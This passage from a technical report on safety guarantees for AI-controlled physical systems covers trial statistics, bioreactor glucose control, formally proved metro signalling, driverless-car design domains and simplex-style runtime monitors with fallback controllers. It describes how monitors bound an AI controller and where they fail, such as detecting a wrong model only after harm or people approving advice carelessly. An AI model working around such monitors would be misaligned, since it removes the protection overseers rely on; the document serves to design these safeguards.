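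The team can treat the missing results as nondeterminism. Anywhere from none to all of the 40 missing patients might have recovered, so between 100 and 140 of the original 200 did. If the drug must beat the placebo even in the least favourable case, it fails here. Good drugs may fail this test too. If a drug raises recovery from 50% to 60% but a fifth of its patients leave for unrelated reasons, only 96 of the 200 count as recovered, fewer than on the placebo. Tracing the missing patients is better than making any assumption about them.

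Poor adherence, where patients don't take the drug as instructed, is less dangerous if the team compares everyone by the group the computer assigned them to. A useless drug has no effect whether or not patients take it, so missed doses don't raise the false-positive rate, but they do make real benefits harder to detect. If a drug helps an extra 10 patients in 100 but only 60% of patients take it, the difference shrinks to about 6 in 100, and the team needs nearly three times as many patients to detect it.

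Counting only the patients who took their pills can bias a trial's result, because those patients differ from the rest in other ways too. The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs, reported an example in 1980. Among men on the placebo, 15% of those who took at least 80% of their capsules died within five years, compared with 28% of those who took fewer. The capsules contained no drug, so they can't explain the gap.

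Other assumptions need ordinary checks. Doctors who enrol patients must not know which treatment comes next, or they may steer healthier patients towards the drug. The people who judge recovery should not know which treatment each patient received. One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, an assumption that is often false for vaccines.

### Sugar, pumps and living cells

Many modern drugs are proteins that companies grow in Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cells. The cells live in a stirred tank and eat glucose, which a pump supplies. The balance for glucose is

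dG/dt = (F/V)(G_in − G) − qX.

G is the glucose concentration in the tank, and G_in is the glucose concentration in the feed. F is the feed rate, V is the liquid volume, X is the number of living cells per litre, and q is the rate at which each cell uses glucose. Conservation of mass justifies the form of the equation, and the pump's rating limits F. But q is a closure relation, and it changes with the age and health of the cells.

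The reliable half of the equation is enough to prove that a controller prevents overfeeding. Suppose glucose must stay below 10 g/L, a sensor is accurate to within 1.5 g/L, and the controller adds at most 1 g/L at a time, and only when the sensor reads 6 g/L or less. The true concentration is then at most 7.5 g/L before a dose and 8.5 g/L after it. Cells use up glucose, so between doses the concentration can only fall. The proof doesn't require a value for q, but it must include the sugar in any other feed.

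Starvation is harder to exclude because it depends on how fast the cells consume glucose. *Advanced glucose control strategies leveraging Raman spectroscopy for optimized mammalian cell culture* (Banner, Ray and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of feeding CHO cells over 14 days. In five cultures, staff took samples twice a day, two to six hours apart, and added glucose by hand. In two others, a probe shone a laser into the liquid, and a fitted model estimated the glucose level from the scattered light every 12.5 minutes. A controller used these estimates to run the feed pump.

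The model's typical error was 0.49 g/L on a culture the team had not used to fit it, about the same as the laboratory analyser's error. Automatic control kept glucose much steadier than manual control. In the second phase of the cultures with more glucose, the concentration averaged 5.83 g/L with a standard deviation of 0.46 under automatic control, compared with 4.96 and 2.03 under manual control. The culture with less glucose ran out of it several times under manual control but never fell below 0.68 g/L under automatic control. The cells also produced up to 35% more of the drug under automatic control.

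These are good results for a laboratory, but they aren't a guarantee. The controller added glucose only when the upper end of the model's 99% prediction interval was below the target. This protects against overfeeding but delays feeding, so a specification against starvation would have to use the lower end. A 99% interval also allows about 16 of the roughly 1,600 readings in 14 days to fall outside it. The held-out culture provided 18 glucose samples, but they all came from one batch, so they show little about how much batches differ.

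Cultures with the same cells and equipment can differ a lot. One of the manually fed cultures accumulated lactate, a waste product, and made little of the drug. Banner and colleagues kept it in the fitting data so that the model would also learn from a bad batch.

Better control can also make old records misleading. Under manual control the cells reached at most 42 million per millilitre, but under automatic control they reached 53 million. If cells at the lower density use 4 g/L of glucose a day, a tank with 4 g/L lasts 24 hours, which covers the overnight gap of up to 22 hours between manual samples. At the higher density, it lasts only 19 hours. The team's small control computer overheated between days 10 and 12 and disconnected the controller. If an operator had fallen back on manual sampling and relied on the old records, the cells might have starved.

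### What nobody measures in the tank

Sensors can count cells and measure sugar, but the cells' internal condition is mostly hidden. In *A Hybrid Modeling Framework for Predictive Digital Twins of CHO Cell Culture* (2026), Richelle, Andersson and colleagues describe a model they built at Sartorius, a bioreactor manufacturer. The model combines mass balances with rates fitted to 23 small cultures. To represent harmful by-products that nobody had measured, they added a single "biomaterial" variable, which grows with the number of living cells and the time they have lived.

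The part of the model for sugars and wastes explained 91% of the variation in glucose but only 36% of the variation in lactate, because it missed a late rise in lactate. The complete model can also magnify errors, because it uses the concentrations to predict growth and the growth to predict the concentrations. Richelle and colleagues propose the model for live control but haven't tested it for that purpose.

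Hidden quantities can matter more than the ones engineers usually watch. European Pharmaceutical Review reports that researchers used a model to identify unmeasured cell waste as a limit on growth in continuously fed cultures. Ammonia and lactate, which are usually blamed, did not match the observed growth rates. Even the amount of drug in the tank is hard to track, because laboratories usually measure it infrequently and often with a delay, as *Data-Driven Approach for Bioreactor Monitoring and Prediction in Monoclonal Antibody Production* explains.

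A fitted model is least reliable when an optimiser uses it to search for unusual settings. In *Machine Learning‐Powered Optimization of a CHO Cell Cultivation Process* (2025), a model predicted peaks of 25–26 million cells per millilitre for four selected settings. The real cultures reached only 19–22 million, less than the 24.2 million under standard conditions. The search was mainly for settings that would produce the most drug, but a proof that relied on the predicted cell numbers would have failed in all four cases.

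ARIA has a pilot with AstraZeneca, which a job advertisement on Jobijoba describes as modelling drug manufacturing with formal safety specifications. University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists the pilot as running from January 2025 to November 2027 and gives no results. The easiest specifications would limit the equipment's settings, such as temperature, pressure and stirring speed. Product quality is harder to guarantee inside the tank, but a factory can test each batch and refuse to release a bad one. As with the spoiled vaccine, this protects patients from a bad batch but not from a shortage.

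### Where more work would help

A warehouse manager can count the boxes in stock. If that count is accurate, accurate records of what comes in and goes out will keep the total right, because current stock equals the earlier count plus arrivals minus departures. Most of the remaining work concerns suppliers, who may not cooperate.

A trial designer already has the false-positive rate and can maintain it without learning more biology. Money is better spent on tracing patients who drop out and preventing changes to the trial plan.

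Bioreactor engineers can model the liquid with sound physics, but their models of the cells rely on rules fitted to data. More readings from one batch do little to help predict the next, so the engineers need data from more batches, each of which takes about two weeks. Until they have that data, they can realistically aim for proofs about pumps and sugar but not about growth and yield.

| Domain and check | Has it | Appears to have it | Evidence |
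|---|---|---|---|
| **Supply chains** | | | |
| Boundary and harm | A ban on delivering spoiled batches | A guarantee that patients get the drug | Refusing a batch can cause a shortage |
| Dynamics | The stock identity | Dependable lead times | Customs delays vary widely, according to HASH/ARIA |
| Measurement | Physical counts | Accurate stock records | 65% of records were wrong in the study by DeHoratius and Raman |
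| Actions | Limits on orders and routes | Freedom to move identical drugs between countries | Countries approve and label drugs separately |
| Simulators | Petri nets of documented processes | Planning software that matches practice | Planners routinely adjust its output |
| Strategic behaviour | Stock already in the building | Independent suppliers that keep their promises | Some suppliers won't share data |
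| **Clinical trials** | | | |
| Boundary and harm | A limit on false successes | Benefit to each patient | Trials compare groups |
| Dynamics | Known probabilities from randomisation | An understanding of the disease | Fisher's argument uses no biology |
| Measurement | Outcomes of patients who stay | Outcomes of everyone | Dropout can turn 50% recovery into 62.5% |
| Actions | Fixed rules for early looks and changes | Freedom to look at any time | Ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to 19.3% |
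| Simulators | Simulations of the random assignment | Predictions of who will benefit | The simulation needs no model of patients |
| Strategic behaviour | Hidden assignment and registered plans | Honest reporting of every trial | Twenty trials of a useless drug have a 40% chance of a false success |
| **Bioreactors** | | | |
| Boundary and harm | Limits on equipment and glucose | A guarantee of product quality | Quality also depends on the cells |
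| Dynamics | Mass balances | Laws of cell growth | The model by Richelle and colleagues explained 36% of the variation in lactate |
| Measurement | Frequent glucose estimates | The condition of the cells | Unmeasured waste can limit growth |
| Actions | A pump with a maximum rate | Protection from starvation | The controller disconnected in the test by Banner and colleagues |
| Simulators | Models of familiar batches | Predictions for new settings | Real cell numbers fell short in all four selected settings |
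| Strategic behaviour | Cells with no aims of their own | Records that stay valid under a new controller | Peak cell density rose from 42 to 53 million per millilitre |

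## Changing a system so that it can be guaranteed

A domain that fails a check may pass it after engineering changes, such as the locked case over the tenant's thermometer or the limit on routes in a core router. Each change has drawbacks, which the assessor has to weigh against the value of the guarantee.

| Change | Check it helps with | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add sensors | Measurement | Read the water tank's gauge every ten minutes instead of hourly | Equipment and maintenance |
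| Limit rates | Actions | Let the flushing valve open for ten minutes a day | An hour's flushing takes six days |
| Install interlocks | Actions, strategic behaviour | Lock the flushing valve when the tank holds less than 770 m³ | No flushing below that volume |
| Separate subsystems | Boundary, computation | Give the safety system its own gauge, wiring and computer | Duplicate equipment |
| Restrict operating conditions | Dynamics, simulators | Run a driverless bus only in good visibility | No service at other times |
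| Fix rules by contract | Strategic behaviour | Pay a brewery to stop drawing water during pump repairs | Money, and the brewery may break its promise |
| Keep the AI advisory | Actions | Have a person approve each action | Slower decisions, and people may approve bad advice |

Sensors can save enough money to cover their cost by giving the controller more freedom. With exact hourly readings, an AI system can safely leave the tank's pump off only at 305 m³ or above, and run it only at 820 m³ or below. With readings every ten minutes, the volume can fall by at most 17.5 m³ or rise by at most 13.3 m³ between readings, so the thresholds move to about 218 and 886 m³. This gives the AI system more room to wait for cheap electricity.

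An interlock, a device that makes an action impossible unless some condition holds, is usually better than a promise. Suppose the brewery draws up to 20 of the town's 100 m³ of water an hour. If it stops drawing water while the pump is being serviced, the longest service that can be proved safe rises from 6.7 to 8.2 hours. A valve that shuts the brewery's pipe whenever the pump is off gives the same result without relying on the brewery's promise.

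Separating a system's safeguard from its controller makes the proof smaller and prevents one fault from disabling both. Canadian nuclear regulation requires a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

Limiting the AI to giving advice is the easiest change, but it gives the weakest protection. A person who has approved a thousand good recommendations may not read the next one carefully. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, treats people as components that nobody can verify. One of his examples is a pump that gives a surgical patient more morphine at the press of a button and has to be safe whatever the patient does. The same standard makes sense for an operator who approves an AI system's advice, so the limits on the equipment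 should stay in place.

### Driverless trains in Paris

Engineers had made metro signalling suitable for proof, mostly before anyone attempted one. Line 14 opened in October 1998 as the first fully driverless metro line in Paris. Its developers wrote the safety software with the B method, in which engineers use logic and set theory to state what a program must do, then refine that statement step by step into code. At each step they prove that the new version does only what the previous one allowed.

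*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes the two main jobs of such software. The interlocking part prevents two trains from being on the same section of track at once. The automatic pilot applies the emergency brake if a train goes too fast, so it needs data on where the train is and how quickly it can stop on the slopes ahead.

For line 14, the team wrote more than 110,000 lines of B and translated them into 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language. The team had to prove 27,800 individual statements, called proof obligations, according to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on an engineers' mailing list. Software proved most of them automatically. People had to guide the other 8.1%, or about 2,250 proofs, which took 7.1 person-months, roughly 16 proofs per person per working day.

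Lecomte and colleagues report that nobody found a bug in the proved software after the proofs were complete, either in testing or in more than 20 years of operation. The software was still at version 1.0 in 2007, according to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023). The original system's record ends in the 2020s. According to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*, the company replaced the old automation, and the new system entered service in February 2024. CLEARSY, the maker of the B tool, credits the method with over 25 years of reliability in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), but does not mention the replacement.

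This record is impressive, though most of it comes from companies that sell the method or the trains. It is also weak statistical evidence by itself. By the rule of three, 25 years without a failure on one line only supports the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 12% a year. Other lines add to the evidence. *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) reports that Siemens adapted the line 14 product for many other metros, and that around 100 lines use an Alstom product whose code also comes from B. But these lines don't all run the same software, so we can't simply add up their years.

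### What the track did before the proof

A train can't swerve, so the model needs little more than the train's position along the line, its speed and the settings of the points. Line 14 also runs in tunnels, has doors along its platforms and is used only by its operator, so the signalling does not have to predict what pedestrians, cyclists or other companies' vehicles will do. A stopped train is normally safe, unless a fire or a medical emergency makes it urgent to reach a station.

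With these three features, the central safety argument is short. Suppose a train travels at 60 km/h, and its brakes take at most two seconds to act and then slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second. It covers at most 33 metres before the brakes act and at most 139 metres while braking, so it stops within 172 metres. If the controller keeps 172 metres of empty track ahead of every train, no train can hit the one in front.

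Driverless metros opened in Lille in 1983 and Vancouver in 1985 without B proofs, so fixed track, exclusive access and a safe stopped state were enough to make driverless trains practical. B proofs dealt with the remaining risk that the software would apply the safety rules incorrectly.

These features have serious drawbacks. The tunnels are expensive to dig, and the trains can go nowhere else. Cautious spacing also reduces the number of trains that can run. If the controller can only detect which 300-metre section a train is in, it has to keep a whole section empty, which is 128 metres more than the train needs to brake. Newer systems track each train's position and keep a moving stretch of track clear instead. Siemens Mobility says that trains on line 14 now run 85 seconds apart.

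The software proofs also leave several assumptions to check. Lecomte and colleagues stress that a formal method alone is not enough to demonstrate safety, because engineers also have to consider hardware failures and write a sound specification for the whole system. For New York's line 7, engineers formalised the argument for the whole signalling system as short models of a page or two each. The track data also have to be correct. People used to take more than six months to check 100,000 items against 1,000 rules, but a computer takes minutes once someone has formalised the rules.

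Railways now have good reasons to continue. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that the European standard for railway software recommends formal methods for the most critical functions. It also cites a European study that projected benefits worth about five times the cost.

### Roads and operational design domains

A car's braking is about as easy to model as a train's. Suppose a driverless car reacts within half a second and its brakes slow it by at least 5 m/s every second. It can stop within 75 metres from 90 km/h and within 30 metres from 54 km/h.

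The modeller also has to account for what might enter those 75 metres. If a child can step out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead, the car has to drive at 18 km/h or less to be sure of stopping. If the child can step out at any distance, no speed is low enough. On line 14, walls and platform doors keep people off the track, but on an ordinary street the modeller has to assume something about the child. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, but the evidence for their safety comes largely from testing and accident records.

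Developers of self-driving vehicles limit the problem by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. It might include certain mapped roads, speeds up to 90 km/h and visibility of at least 75 metres, and exclude snow. This makes the model smaller but the service less useful. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a vehicle validated under particular conditions also has to keep checking whether they still hold, and work out how any change affects safety. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

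A car that is about to leave its domain must hand over control or stop. The engineering body SAE International defines widely used levels of driving automation. A level 3 car may ask a human to take over, while a level 4 car has to reach a safe condition by itself, for example by parking at the roadside. The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds.

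The proof has to cover what happens when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, as well as normal driving. If a car enters a fog bank at 90 km/h and can see only 30 metres ahead, it may need 75 metres to stop. Switching to a cautious mode at that point is too late. The car has to detect the fog in advance, or drive slowly wherever a fog bank might be hidden.

### Monitors and fallback controllers, step by step

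The simplex architecture is a standard way to use a controller that nobody can verify, such as a large neural network. It follows a principle Sha calls "using simplicity to control complexity". The advanced controller normally runs the system, a simple backup has a safety proof, and a decision module chooses between them.

Suppose an AI system runs the town's pump and tries to buy electricity when it is cheap. The backup is the earlier rule, which turns the pump on at or below 305 m³ and off above that. If the tank starts at any volume between 200 and 900 m³, this rule keeps it safe, so every volume in that range is recoverable. The gauge gives an exact reading every hour.

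1. Check that the observations fit the model. If the tank held 600 m³ an hour ago and the pump was off, the new reading should be between 495 and 560. Suppose it is 520.
2. Work out what the next action could do. The AI system proposes to leave the pump off, so the volume in an hour could be anywhere from 415 to 480.
3. Check that the backup could still recover. It could from every volume in that range, so the action goes ahead.
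4. Otherwise, switch to the backup. If the tank held 290 m³, leaving the pump off could take it down to 185, so the backup would take over and start the pump.

The decision module has to act before the system breaks the limit. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives the example of a car that must stay at least a foot from other cars. If the monitor waits until the gap is one foot, a collision may already be unavoidable, so it needs to monitor the stopping distance instead.

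ModelPlex is a method for deriving such monitors from a safety proof, together with a proof that the monitors themselves are correct. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a water tank with maximum level m, current level x and at most ε between control decisions. The controller may choose any net inflow f up to

f ≤ (m − x) / ε.

The town's tank holds 820 m³, its maximum is 900 m³, and decisions are an hour apart. This gives 80 m³ an hour, exactly the most the pump can add. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a traditional simplex monitor concentrates on the safety of the control decisions. ModelPlex also checks whether the water then behaves as the model predicted.

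*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes how to use a stored plan when no backup has been proved safe in advance. At each step, an unverified planner proposes a plan that starts with the AI system's next action and ends in a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside. A checker tests the whole plan. If it passes, the system takes the first action and stores the rest. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the last plan that passed.

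The system therefore always has a safe plan, as long as it starts with one and the checker and its model are correct. In one case study, neural networks guided 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. The aircraft kept 1,500 feet apart with the checker in place, but the same networks caused a collision when they controlled aircraft directly.

These designs also reduce performance. In the extreme case, a checker that rejected every new plan would be safe but useless. Sha says that a Boeing 777 under its sophisticated normal controller should stay within the limits that its simpler backup, based on the older 747's, can handle. The aircraft then can't use any manoeuvre beyond those limits, even if the normal controller could perform it safely.

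### When a fallback is not enough

A decision module can block a bad command before it takes effect, but it can detect a wrong model only from what has already happened. In the warehouse fire described earlier, the volume fell from 306 to 141 m³ between two hourly readings, so the monitor would have raised the alarm after the tank had passed its lower limit. With exact readings every ten minutes, the first would show a fall of 27.5 m³, more than the model's maximum of 17.5 m³. The backup would then start the pump, and staff would have about an hour and three quarters to reduce demand. If the gauge could be wrong by 20 m³, a single fall of that size would not be enough to show that the model was wrong.

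Mitsch and Platzer accept that a guarantee is impossible if the real system can deviate from the model without limit. The modeller has to bound how far the system can deviate before the monitor reacts, and the backup has to work everywhere within that bound. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that a backup designed for the undamaged system no longer works. If the tank's pump burns out, the AI system and the backup both lose their only means of adding water.

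Some systems have no fallback state that stays safe indefinitely. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying a group of aircraft in circles that don't cross, which gives people time to intervene. This is safe only until fuel runs low, and a model that leaves out fuel would wrongly imply that the aircraft could circle forever. A grid has to keep supplying hospitals. An insulin pump that switches itself off can kill the patient, though more slowly than an overdose. For these systems, the fallback has to be a reduced service that has been proved safe for long enough for help to arrive.

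### Whether a guarantee makes monitoring pointless

A guarantee about a physical system depends on assumptions, as in the example of the tank's gauge, and a runtime monitor checks whether those assumptions still hold. The sceptic who thought a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless was treating the guarantee as unconditional.

In a simplex design, the safety proof also covers the monitoring. Nobody has shown that the AI system's own choices are safe, so the guarantee comes from the check before each action and cannot make monitoring redundant.

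The objection does apply to people who advertise a guarantee without stating its conditions, or who count an alarm as a safeguard when nobody can act on it.

### Accept, narrow, rebuild or refuse

After the checks, the assessor has four options. Suppose a hospital wants a driverless bus to run between two of its buildings.

- **Accept** the proposal if every assumption has a limit backed by evidence, the proof holds within those limits, and the fallback works in time. The bus qualifies if it runs on a fenced private road, its brakes have passed their tests, and it can stop safely anywhere on the route.
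- **Narrow** it if the proof fails only in conditions that the operator can detect early and leave safely. If the road is sometimes foggy, the bus can run only on clear days and stop before the fog becomes too thick.
- **Rebuild** the system if a particular change would supply a missing limit at a reasonable cost. If a public footpath crosses the road, the hospital can install gates that lock before the bus arrives.
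- **Refuse** to call the system guaranteed if nobody can limit one of the paths to the harm, if there is no adequate fallback, or if the necessary changes would make the system useless. If the route goes through a crowded town centre, the bus might have to crawl so slowly that passengers would rather walk.

The choice between narrowing a system's use and rebuilding it usually depends on cost. If fog stops the bus on 20 days a year and each lost day costs £500, a £40,000 sensor that lets it run safely in fog pays for itself in four years. The assessor should repeat the checks after any change, because a change that reduces one risk may create another. For example, gates that keep people off the road could also trap someone on it.

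An AI system can sometimes be used without a guarantee. The hospital might still run the bus through the town centre with a safety driver and good test results, as long as it doesn't tell passengers that the bus has been proved safe.
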